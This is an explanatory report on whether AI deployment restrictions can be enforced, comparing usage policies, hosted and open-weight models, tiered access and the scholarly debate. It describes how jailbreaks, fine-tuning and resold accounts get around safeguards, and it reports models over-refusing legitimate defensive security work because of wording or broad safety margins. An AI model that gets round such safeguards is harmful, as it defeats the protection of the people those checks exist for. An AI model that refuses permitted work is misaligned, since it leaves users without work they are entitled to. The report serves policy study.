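# Whether deployment restrictions on general-purpose AI models can be enforced

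## What a deployment restriction is and where it can be enforced

A general-purpose AI model, which researchers often call a foundation model, is a large model that a developer trains on broad data and that people can use for many different tasks. Examples include Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. The same model can draft a contract, look for bugs in a program and tutor a child in chemistry without being rebuilt for each task.

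A deployment restriction is a limit that a developer or a government sets on what people use a model for, who uses it, or how much of it they can access. Safety arguments often depend on these limits. A scoped safety claim, for instance, is a claim that a model is safe if people use it within stated limits. If the limits fail, the claim may still be true, but it no longer applies to how the model is being used. People disagree about how often the limits fail, partly because they don't distinguish between different limits, different meanings of "enforce" and different places where a model can run.

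### Limits on use, on users and on access

A restriction on use forbids using a model for a particular purpose. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, forbids customers from discovering or exploiting weaknesses in a computer system without the owner's authorisation.

User-group restrictions limit which people or organisations may use a model, or where it may be used. Anthropic's Supported Regions Policy limits where the company offers its services, and customers may not use Claude or give anyone else access to it in breach of that policy. Restrictions can also depend on a firm's size. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) reports that Alibaba Cloud's licence for its Qwen-VL model restricted firms with more than 100 million users.

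A restriction on access level sets how much of a model's capability each user gets. For example, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program offers qualifying security professionals advanced hacking-related abilities with fewer automatic blocks than ordinary customers face. Under this kind of tiered access, customers use the same model, but the safeguards depend on how they have been vetted.

Other writers use finer categories. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for responding to incidents with advanced models, lists restrictions on users, frequency of access, capabilities and use cases, as well as full shutdown. In this report, access level covers limits on both frequency and capabilities, and a shutdown is the option left when no narrower limit is enough.

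All three kinds are hard to apply to a general-purpose model because the same abilities serve permitted and forbidden ends. Anthropic's hacking rule, for example, expressly allows security testing on systems that the user owns, with the owner's authorisation, or within a "bug bounty" scheme that pays outsiders to report flaws. An attacker and an authorised tester may type the same request, and the permission that distinguishes them exists outside the conversation. The rule on tracking people raises the same problem, since it forbids monitoring a person's activity but allows screening a bank account for fraud if the account holder agreed to it.

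Klyman's closest analogy is the 3D printer. Public libraries have banned patrons from printing untraceable guns, but the same printer can make a gun or a shelf bracket. A developer can sometimes remove an ability by changing what the model is trained on. Klyman notes, for example, that OpenAI reduced the amount of inappropriate erotic material in GPT-4's training data. This approach suits content the developer is willing to withhold from everyone, but it suits hacking poorly because defenders need much the same skills as attackers.

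### Preventing, detecting and penalising a breach

"Enforcement" covers three separate jobs, and a provider can do one of them well while failing at the others.

Prevention means stopping a forbidden use before the user gets anything from it. Developers train models to refuse certain requests and add safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers they classify as dangerous. Some users get past both with a jailbreak, a way of prompting that defeats a model's safeguards. Providers can also verify who a customer is before granting access. Banks call this "know your customer", but the practice does not transfer neatly to AI models. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training*, a survey of controls that apply while a model is running, that identity rules for computing providers were written for large, identifiable customers who commit to long jobs. Ordinary use of a model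 consists of many small requests, many of them sent by programs.

Detection means finding out that a breach has happened, whether during the conversation or weeks later in the logs. Penalising means imposing consequences on whoever did it. Anthropic may warn a customer, slow or limit the service, or suspend or terminate access. Contract law backs these penalties, since Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) form a contract that includes the usage policy. How well that contract would hold up in court is a separate question.

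Blocking requests, identifying offenders and keeping them out are separate jobs, and it is easy to mistake success at one for success at another. Anthropic warns that a block does not by itself indicate a violation, so the number of blocked requests does not show how many people broke the rules. A provider that reviews its logs a week late may identify the offender without having prevented anything. A ban does little to stop someone who can open a second account, which is presumably why Anthropic separately forbids evading a ban that way.

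The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) shows how one company moved between prevention and detection. Until October 2022, outside developers needed OpenAI's advance approval for applications they built on its models. In November 2022 OpenAI stopped asking them even to register and turned to a mix of automated and manual monitoring. This in effect replaced much of its prevention with detection, which scales better. The version in force since 20 November 2026 again requires advance approval, but only for customers with national security, law enforcement or intelligence purposes and for businesses whose service lets third parties reach OpenAI's models directly.

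### Where the model runs

The jobs a developer can do, of the three, depend mostly on who holds the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever has the weights can run the model and alter it. A hosted model's weights stay on servers that the developer or a platform controls, and users access the model over the internet, whereas anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. The usual way to alter a model is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples. This changes its behaviour and can make it stop refusing requests.

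| Where the model runs | Who can see use | Who can block a request | Who can end access | Who can change the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer; customers only through fine-tuning that the developer offers |
| Third-party platform, such as a cloud provider | The platform; the developer only where the terms provide for it | The platform; the developer's trained refusals also come with the model | The platform; the developer by agreement with it | The developer, by supplying a new version; customers through any fine-tuning on offer |
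| Customer's isolated network | The customer | The customer; trained refusals remain | The customer | The developer can train a replacement; the customer decides whether to install it |
| Weights in others' hands | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model | Nobody, unless the holder depends on a rented platform | Whoever holds the weights |

The top row is the arrangement most people picture, and the one where developers can most easily keep their promises. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) uses it as a template, proposing that people should reach the most capable systems only through hosted interfaces or structured agreements "with identity, logging, and revocation", one tool for each of the three jobs.

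A developer can lose sight of how its model is used when a cloud platform hosts it. Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI host Claude and sell it to their own customers. According to Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, the technology that Anthropic supplies for this gives it no access to those customers' inputs or outputs. The exception is what the company calls Covered Models, for which Anthropic may keep inputs and outputs and review them for safety, even when the customer came through a cloud. So a developer has to negotiate, model by model, how much it can see of use on a platform. The entries in the cloud platform row on ending access and changing the model are inferences from who runs the servers, and individual contracts may differ.

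On an isolated network, the developer has almost no means of enforcing a deployment restriction. The clearest evidence is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. The court listed three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude: training, safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and the usage policy. On Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, the second layer is only a monitor that records risk scores. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. Anthropic also cannot see prompts, or alter or shut down a model once it is deployed. To change the model, it has to train a new one, which the cloud providers and the Pentagon then test independently. The court called the usage policy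 in this setting "a purely contractual limit".

These facts were undisputed, which makes them better evidence than a company's account of its own product. The wider case is less settled. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in a parallel proceeding a federal appeals court ruled for the government in September 2026, on the ground that the Secretary had stayed within his authority. The case matters here because it leaves the developer unable to notice a breach, which only the party bound by the restriction can do.

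Outsiders who hold a model's weights can remove even its trained refusals. Developers of open-weight models still write rules for their use, and *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) compares several sets. A violation can end the licence for Meta's Llama 4, and leads to restrictions on usage for Google's Gemma and for DeepSeek's models. These penalties are not backed by a means of detecting violations, and ending a licence does not delete the model from someone's disk. Klyman (2024) likewise argued that developers of open models have few ways to monitor use when people run the model on their own machines or when another company hosts it.

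Ansari's survey gives a rough measure of how much the host's cooperation matters. He rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and enforcing limits on a running model, and found that fifteen use technology that is already in commercial use. The rating records only that the technology exists, and by his own analysis the result holds only when the deployer cooperates and the user has low to medium skill. He found no mechanism adequate against a deployer with a state's resources. Fine-tuning removes the controls inside the model, but controls outside it can survive when the model runs on a rented platform. The ratings are one author's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the twenty, agreed exactly on five and differed by one step on the other two.

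### What usage policies contain

Most restrictions on use are in a usage policy, which many developers call an acceptable use policy. This is the part of a developer's terms that lists forbidden uses. The model card, a document published with the model to describe it, may also list "out-of-scope" uses, but Klyman notes that it is not an enforceable contract. Developers also set rules for the model's own behaviour, whereas a usage policy binds the user. The model may or may not refuse a use that the policy forbids.

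Klyman's survey is the fullest picture of these policies, but it is now out of date because he last updated his list in April 2024. He collected the policies of 30 developers, 12 of which released the weights of their main model and 18 of which did not, and found 127 distinct categories of forbidden use. Anthropic's policy had 69 of them, OpenAI's and Cohere's had 46 each, and the policy of the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had only 6. Misinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 policies and child sexual abuse material in 21, while only 7 policies explicitly mentioned weapons.

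Klyman counted a category only where a policy named it in nearly identical words, and all 30 policies also had a general ban on content that violates the law, so a developer with a short list was not necessarily permissive. The length of a list also doesn't show how strictly a developer enforced it. Developers of open models averaged 24.5 prohibitions, compared with 20 for developers of closed models. One of Klyman's explanations is that developers may lose less by adding prohibitions when nobody can enforce them against individual users.

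Providers' terms still differed in November 2025. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and xAI. All five prohibited illegal activity, incitement to violence and harm to children, but only Anthropic and OpenAI had a category for weapons. The paper also notes that OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, although its service terms stated that its services were not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition.

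The two most detailed policies have changed substantially since Klyman coded them. Anthropic's old version had separate sections on prohibited uses and prohibited business cases. Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* announced a new structure from June 2024, with rules that apply to every user. The current version, which the policy tracker ConductAtlas dates to 12 November 2026, combines universal prohibitions with conditions for high-risk uses and has no blanket ban on any industry. For instance, a customer whose product gives personal medical or legal advice must have a qualified person review the advice and must tell the recipient that AI was involved. Similar conditions cover vehicles, robots and industrial machinery controlled by a model. Anthropic may also write different limits into contracts with government customers.

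OpenAI has gone back and forth on military work. Klyman reports that in January 2024 the company deleted a line forbidding "military and warfare" uses. The OpenAI policy of November 2026 forbids weapons development and use, and requires the company's approval for national security work, with case-by-case exceptions for particular partners.

Both companies also regulate how people obtain their models. Anthropic forbids unauthorised resale, and OpenAI requires approval for intermediaries. Both restrict distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it gains some of the same abilities. OpenAI's ban also covers using its models to write training tasks or grade another model's answers when the result would be a substitute for its own. Such rules are common enough that *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (2026), a study of operators who pass on access to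 a provider's model to their own users, sorts them into five types: bans on automated access, sharing accounts, reselling the service, claiming extra free allowances and evading usage limits. A reseller who breaks these rules may never ask the model for anything forbidden, but the provider knows less about who its users are, and its restrictions on user group and access level both depend on that knowledge.

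## The three main answers and where they part

People who study deployment restrictions mostly agree that resellers, jailbreaks and leaks can defeat them, but they draw different conclusions. Some think restrictions can work as long as someone controls the servers the model runs on. Sceptics think users get around restrictions so easily that anyone judging a model's safety should assume the model has no restrictions. Others think restrictions make misuse slower and more expensive, and that the delay is worthwhile if society uses it to prepare.

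### Limits can hold while someone controls the servers

Shevlane (2022) set out the theory behind this view in *Structured Access*. He proposed that developers stop distributing copies of their models and instead let people use them through "controlled, arm's length interactions", which in practice mostly means using a hosted model.

He starts by observing that a trained model is both a file of numbers that people can inspect, copy and pass on, and a tool that does useful work on the right computer. A developer who publishes the file gives away both the information and the tool, while one who keeps the file and sells answers gives customers only limited use of the tool.

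Shevlane argues that developers can't publish most of the how-to knowledge about a technology and hold back only the dangerous part, because users either know too little to run the technology at all or know enough to run it for any purpose. Microsoft researchers tried something like this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code that makes it produce text, so users either couldn't run it or found substitute code online and could use it without restriction. A developer also can't take information back after sharing it, or stop the recipients from sharing it further.

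Shevlane then separates use controls from modification and reproduction controls. Use controls govern who may use the system, for what, and with which abilities. The developer can build them into the model or into the procedure for getting access. A developer that does not want its model to give medical diagnoses could strip medical text from the training data, or vet customers and turn away anyone who plans to use the model for diagnosis. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the model or building their own copy. Shevlane thinks use controls depend on them, because a user who can retrain a model can train the safeguards out of it.

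Hosting a model makes restrictions on its use easier to enforce. The developer can monitor what users send, block people who break the rules, cap the number of requests, give different customers different abilities, and withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous. It can also allow some fine-tuning by vetting each proposed change. The restrictions hold only if the developer can see what people do with the model and cut them off, and if users cannot change or rebuild it themselves.

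Shevlane's main example shows another weakness, which he does not dwell on. OpenAI sorted uses of GPT-3 into those it considered generally safe, such as extracting keywords, those it forbade, such as spam, and those it judged case by case. It did not want outside developers to build open-ended chatbots, though it would probably have approved a bot that answered only mathematics questions. By the end of November 2022, OpenAI had stopped requiring advance approval and had released its own open-ended chatbot, ChatGPT. A developer that controls the servers can enforce a rule, but it can also change the rule whenever it likes, and a safety claim that relied on the old rule then no longer applies to the product.

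Developers now argue for server control of much more capable models. In June 2026 Anthropic launched one underlying model under two names. The public got Claude Fable 5. When its safety classifiers detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Claude Mythos 5, without the hacking safeguards. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biology researchers without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the hacking ones. The company keeps all traffic to models of this class for 30 days to catch attacks that spread over many requests.

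Anthropic published several tests of these safeguards. With the classifiers on, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of hacking tasks, but nobody in that test tried to evade the classifiers. The bug bounty is better evidence because outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across many requests, and didn't find one. However, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards one in a brief testing window. An unnamed outside partner also found that Fable 5 refused every harmful request made in a single message, even when the tester used one of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, but a serious attacker would send more than one message. Anthropic also chose which results to publish.

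OpenAI puts more weight on who is asking. In February, its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot that gave vetted security workers fewer restrictions, alongside baseline safeguards for everyone. In April the company said it would extend the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less, for the customers it had vetted most closely. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that cyber risk "isn't defined by the model alone" but also depends on the user, the evidence that the user is trustworthy, and the level of access. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets the sensitive abilities.

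By August, the top tiers of OpenAI's Daybreak programme had very few technical limits left. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), one tier offered GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level hacking safeguards, and the other offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, which in testing answered 95% of requests tied to advanced security work. Preventing misuse by those customers therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI having admitted the right people.

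The stakes rose again in September, when OpenAI published its *Safety overview* (2026) alongside the broad release of GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rates "Critical" for hacking. The rating means that a model, given suitable tools and access, could discover new security holes in many strongly defended systems and work out its own attacks on them without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI released the model because it judged the added protections sufficient, and those protections are restrictions in the sense used here. If they fail, the public will have access to those hacking abilities.

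There is some evidence that developers catch people who misuse their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that include hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance and fraud. These cases show that a provider can police a hosted model, but not how much misuse it misses, since the report leaves out operations that nobody noticed. A provider can also cut off access to a hosted model entirely. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the June launch and later restored it, which no developer could do with a model that people had downloaded.

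People who hold this view concede that enforcement has limits. Shevlane calls controlling a model that runs on the user's own hardware "an uphill struggle", and he admits that some products, such as self-driving cars, can't depend on a remote server. Anthropic thinks completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible, and aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them at scale. OpenAI warns that it may know less about who is making a request and why when customers use a third-party platform. It also acknowledged, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), that the limits on Astra will block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own vulnerabilities.

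Shevlane also takes seriously the objection that structured access gives AI companies power over everyone else. He replies that governments can set the rules, as they do when they forbid shops to sell alcohol to minors. And he doubts that handing out copies of a model would spread power evenly. If handcuffs became widely available, police officers would benefit most, because the law allows them to make arrests. Similarly, an employee can't simply turn a worker-surveillance system on the boss. This is a fair answer to people who equate open release with democracy, but it doesn't show that the companies will choose well before governments set those rules.

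### Users get round the limits, so a safety judgement should ignore them

The best-known sceptical argument, which has little to do with clever attacks, is that a model can lack the information it needs to recognise misuse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made it in March 2024 in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might just say that a project deadline is close and ask the recipient to look at a document. Everything malicious is in the document or behind the link, and the model that wrote the email has access to neither. A model would have to refuse to write emails to be sure of never helping with phishing.

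They find the same problem elsewhere. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would mostly ask general questions about synthetic biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be sure of never helping. A model that refused to write anything false could still summarise true news stories, and a propagandist could add misleading context afterwards. They cite research that found true but misleading material far more influential on social media than falsehoods, 50 times more in the case of vaccine hesitancy. A model also can't tell whether the essay someone wants help with is homework.

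Narayanan and Kapoor argue from this that a model usually lacks the information that separates misuse from ordinary use, because the user controls what the model gets to see. Training it to refuse will therefore let some harmful requests through and block some harmless ones. They accept that developers might one day fix jailbreaks, but even a model that nobody could jailbreak would still write the phishing email. The main defences therefore have to be at the point of attack, like the email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses already used against phishing. Red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, can't tell a developer whether people can misuse a model, because "the answer is always yes". It can only give early warning of what attackers will be able to do.

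Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so a model should refuse to make them, and memorised copyrighted text is a similar case. They first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, then withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model can't detect whether the person consented. They still think it is worthwhile for a developer to refuse all nudity, even though this blocks legitimate images, whereas refusing all emails would be absurd.

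That last concession has become more important since 2024, because Anthropic has made the same kind of trade. It said in June 2026 that, for now, most biology and chemistry requests to Fable 5 would go to the weaker model. This avoids having to judge users' intentions, but honest biologists usually get the weaker model too. All the classifiers together took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions, so most customers barely noticed. The same method would be useless against phishing, because too many people need help with emails.

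Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, objected that the slogan goes too far. Some protections belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it, and deciding where each belongs takes case-by-case judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor had already said that aligning models isn't useless, so the disagreement is partly about emphasis. Defenders of structured access can also draw on their essay. They say a company hosting a model can look back over an account with hundreds of requests, and can treat a real attack that used the model's output as evidence of intent. They consider this far easier than judging requests one at a time, and suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse.

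OpenAI later claimed that risk depends on the user as well as the model, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor said. But Narayanan and Kapoor looked to email scanners and other downstream systems for defence, while OpenAI tried to supply the context the model lacks by checking identities and monitoring accounts. Whether OpenAI's approach works depends less on the model than on how much a provider can learn about its customers.

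The other sceptics doubt that providers can learn enough, or can act on what they learn. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that developers have very few technical ways to stop misuse, partly for the reason Narayanan and Kapoor gave and partly because researchers keep defeating the safeguards. A developer whose safeguards fail must rely on its terms. Users break those terms all the time, and when Henderson and Lemley wrote, no developer had gone beyond suspending accounts to seek damages or a court order. Licences for Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, almost universally prohibit making intimate images of people without their consent. Many people used it to make such images, and no developer sued them. Henderson and Lemley suspect that the legal case is weak, chiefly because the companies probably have no copyright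 in what they are trying to control. They don't think cost explains the lack of lawsuits, since the firms are among the largest in the world.

They therefore warn policymakers against taking the terms "at face value" until a court has tested them. They would rather have legislatures separate good uses from bad than leave it to "private fiat", and they admit that if they are right, developers have even fewer tools against harmful misuse. The legal part of their argument doesn't depend on the state of the technology. The technical part relies on studies from 2023 and 2024, before Anthropic and OpenAI built their current safeguards, so it deserves less weight for the newest hosted models than for the models of its time.

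*How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian 2026) adds evidence about who the users are. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, studied the trade that resells Claude in China, where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic blocked users by location, then by phone number and payment card, and in April 2026 began asking some of them for a photo ID and a live selfie. Qian claims that every layer of these controls "has produced a corresponding layer of evasion infrastructure", run by people who sell ways past it. When Anthropic bans an account, the suppliers replace it within hours. She adds that a terrorist could plausibly take the same route as a programmer who only wants help with code.

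Some of Qian's account comes from informal conversations, and she says that parts of the trade are hard to verify. The comparison with terrorists is also limited, because by her description a reseller forwards the customer's request to Anthropic and passes the answer back, unless it cheats by substituting another model. The request therefore still runs on Anthropic's servers and meets its classifiers. Hiding their identity lets users get around a ban or a rule about who may buy, but it doesn't get them answers that Anthropic blocks for everybody. Qian's evidence does count heavily against any safeguard that depends on knowing who the user is, including the tiers that OpenAI now relies on. She also grants that blocking raises the cost of access, even if it "rarely stops determined users".

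None of these writers explicitly says that people should judge a model as if it had no restrictions. That conclusion comes from combining their claims that ordinary-looking requests get past safeguards, that usage terms deter nobody, and that banned users return under other names. For Fable 5, it would mean setting aside the results with classifiers on and judging the release by what Mythos 5 can do. That would be the right test for a model with public weights, but it seems too strict for a hosted model because it ignores the requests that classifiers stop and the operations that providers break up.

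### Limits buy time, and the time is what matters

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, shares most of the fears of people who want tight restrictions. She agrees that AI may make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen, that some people will try, and that one success could kill thousands or even millions. But she rejects the usual conclusion that the only remedy is to keep models with these capabilities out of almost everyone's hands indefinitely.

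Toner's objection depends on a distinction between two kinds of target. A policy can target the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given time. Training them takes an enormous number of advanced chips, so a government can hope to track who is doing it. Or a policy can target a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. The cost of reaching any fixed capability falls quickly after the first developer gets there. She estimates that a capability that at first requires a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. Misuse by terrorists is a problem of the second type, because an attacker needs only a model that is good enough.

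She asks the reader to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept dropping. At first inspectors could watch the large stockpiles and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become more invasive and less effective every year.

Toner thinks opponents of restriction are wrong to stop there, because the danger remains. She proposes treating the gap between the best private models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which people know what attackers will soon have and can prepare. For hacking, she suggests helping infrastructure operators rework their security, building defensive tools with the best available models, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, she suggests screening orders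 for synthetic DNA, developing broader vaccines and stockpiling protective equipment. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers these as sketches.

Toner still favours limited efforts to push back the date when a dangerous ability becomes widely available, and says the existing lag between private models and open equivalents is valuable. Better forecasting would also lengthen this buffer by letting preparation start earlier. On this view, a limit that a determined group defeats after a year has failed if the goal was to keep the ability from them for good, but it may have been worthwhile if hospitals and power companies spent the year fixing their systems. A limit achieves very little if nobody uses the delay to prepare, however well the developer enforces it.

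Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, reached a similar view by asking where people can intervene on the path to harm. A developer creates a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it, a first harm follows, and wider effects come after that. Restricting a model acts on the early steps. Bernardi and colleagues call this capability modification, which includes training a model to refuse, filtering its output, and cutting off customers who break the terms of service. Adaptation acts on the later steps and assumes the capability has already spread.

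They give the example of a criminal who uses a model to write personalised phishing emails to steal company secrets. The company can make the attempt harder by hiding its employees' names and contact details, and less likely to succeed by training staff and limiting how many of them can open sensitive files. It can also reduce the damage from a theft by keeping some false documents on its servers. None of these steps requires knowing which model wrote the emails or whether its developer forbade them.

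Bernardi and colleagues give several reasons why safeguards on the model are not enough. Some developers will release models without any, because safeguards can make the product worse. People who have a model's weights can remove its safeguards cheaply, and people who don't can jailbreak it. Someone may also leak or steal the weights. As training gets cheaper, the number of developers grows, and a rule aimed at a fixed level of ability would eventually have to cover small firms and perhaps individuals. They think rules aimed at whichever models are ahead at the time may stay workable for longer, which is close to Toner's point about frontier targets.

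Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to restrictions, much as countries try to cut emissions while preparing for the warming that happens anyway. Adaptation also reduces a drawback of restricting models. Filtering out virology might hinder a bioterrorist, but it also hinders students and people trying to cure diseases, and a society with better defences can filter less. The phishing case and the other examples illustrate the framework, and Bernardi and colleagues do not claim that any particular measure would work.

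By 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan were making much the same argument. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call nonproliferation "brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint". They think it can delay the spread of models by a few months at most, and that governments would need ever harsher powers to extend the delay. But they also say that restricting access to the most advanced systems might help in the short run. They therefore stop short of treating a model as if it had no restrictions, and they differ from Toner mainly over how long the delay lasts.

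Kapoor and Narayanan base their optimism about hacking on history. Automated tools for finding software flaws have beaten unaided humans for years, and anyone can download them, yet defenders have gained from them because they have deeper access to their own systems. The precedent is good but limited, because OpenAI reports that Astra can exploit flaws as well as find them, across many protected systems, without a person directing each step. Kapoor and Narayanan still expect a rough transition, with schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

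The weak point of this position is that it relies on society to adapt. Kapoor and Narayanan write that the American government has been slow to invest in resilience, which takes legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, while restricting a few companies takes only an executive order. Toner accepts that AI may advance so fast that several new dangers arrive within a few years, and says she doesn't like "our chances" if that happens. New techniques might also make models that are already public much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without warning. Toner does not extend the argument to AI systems that escape human control, because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

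### The points in dispute

All sides in this debate concede roughly the same loss of control when a capable model runs on the user's own machine. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* is the bluntest. It argues that detecting misuse of strong models for weapons of mass destruction "has gone out the window" now that they no longer need a connection to a large data centre, along with any chance of enforcing guardrails or verifying what people use them for. Shevlane would probably agree. The disagreement is mostly about hosted models and depends on six questions.

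1. Can a provider recognise a forbidden use? Narayanan and Kapoor say that a single request often carries no sign of what the user intends. A provider can block a whole subject instead, or judge an account by its history. The answer probably differs between phishing, which looks like office work, and designing a virus, which few customers have reason to do.

2. Can a provider identify its users? Tiered access makes no sense otherwise. Qian's evidence concerns ordinary accounts, which a reseller can replace cheaply. It may be much harder to pose as an established security company in a vetted programme, but her article doesn't test that.

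3. Do limits pass through intermediaries? Shevlane mostly pictured a developer running its own interface. Models now also reach people through cloud platforms, and OpenAI lets firms such as Accenture and CrowdStrike build Daybreak's models into products and services for their own customers. Each extra company can add checks of its own or hide the final user from the developer.

4. Do limits survive changes to the model? Bernardi and colleagues say that small teams with the weights can strip the safeguards cheaply. Shevlane hoped that developers could offer fine-tuning safely by vetting each change, and this needs testing even where the weights never leave the server.

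5. Can the law back the limits? Shevlane left legal methods out of his theory, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that developers' terms would stand up in court. Statutes might do better, because a legislature can bind people who never agreed to a company's terms.

6. How long do the limits matter? Structured access protects one developer's model, and an attacker can go to another developer. If Toner is right about the usual lag, a well-enforced limit could give defenders a couple of years. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, it gives them a few months, and a power company or hospital could hardly overhaul its security in that time.

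## Whether a provider can tell a forbidden use from a permitted one

In Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example, the malicious part of the scheme lies outside the conversation. Software security requests are harder to judge, because the conversation can contain the whole task without revealing its purpose. Suppose someone pastes in the code for a payment system and asks a model to find a flaw in it. The request could come from the owner, who wants to repair the flaw, or from a thief who wants to exploit it. Even code that exploits the flaw has an honest use, since engineers want proof that a bug is serious before they spend a week on it, and they want to rerun the attack afterwards to check the repair. Such requests are called dual-use because the same answer helps both the owner and the thief.

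Permitted and forbidden uses can also be hard to tell apart in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can't make without growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating parts of snake venom that make human blood pressure crash.

### Judging by the wording

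Models trained to refuse dangerous requests seem to rely heavily on vocabulary when deciding what to refuse. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) tested this with 2,390 real examples from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect computer networks. Models refused defensive requests containing security-sensitive words 2.72 times as often as equivalent requests in neutral words. Refusals were even more common when users explicitly said they were authorized to do the work.

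Although that last result looks perverse, a provider can't simply believe the claim, because an attacker can type it just as easily. The study measured the harm to defenders, not how many attackers got help. Still, a refusal that depends on vocabulary is weak evidence of the user's purpose. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) shows a model refusing one request and carrying out another for identical actions. The paper proposes using five parameters to assess what a request asks for rather than how it is phrased.

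OpenAI moved in a similar direction with *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). Its older training taught the model to either comply fully or refuse, depending on whether the prompt was safe. The newer method trains the model to limit what its answer contains, so a dual-use question gets a general answer without the details that would make it dangerous. OpenAI reports that this made answers to dual-use prompts safer and worked about as well as refusal training on plainly malicious ones.

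Withholding details is a sensible way to avoid guessing at users' intentions, and it works best when a general explanation is still useful. A student can learn how a toxin acts on the body without learning how to produce it. But someone with a faulty payment system needs to know which line is wrong and what an attacker could do with it, so general advice about secure programming is nearly useless to them.

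### Blocking a margin of harmless requests

For Fable 5, Anthropic mostly stopped trying to tell good purposes from bad ones in security. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 30 June 2026) explains how the model's safety classifiers decide what to block.

Requests range from clearly harmful to clearly harmless. The clearly harmful ones include building a chain of exploits, which are programs that take advantage of flaws in other software. Ambiguous requests, such as looking for vulnerabilities, are clearly about security but may be defensive. Others are probably harmless but carry a small chance of harm, and the rest are clearly harmless. Anthropic's classifiers block the harmful and ambiguous requests. They also block many of the probably harmless ones, a group Anthropic calls the safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

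Because of the margin, a dangerous request that looks somewhat safer than it is will usually still be blocked. The margin also reduces the damage from jailbreaks, because a user who gets slightly past the classifiers, which Anthropic calls a minor jailbreak, gets answers only to requests that Anthropic never considered very dangerous. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, which makes it less serious than a universal one.

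The margin of caution also leads to refusals for honest users. The low overall block rate that Anthropic reported at launch includes people who never ask about security or biology, and security workers fared much worse. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* describes an open letter in which dozens of practitioners said the model's refusals of basic defensive tasks had become a joke in their field on launch day. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, also thought the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

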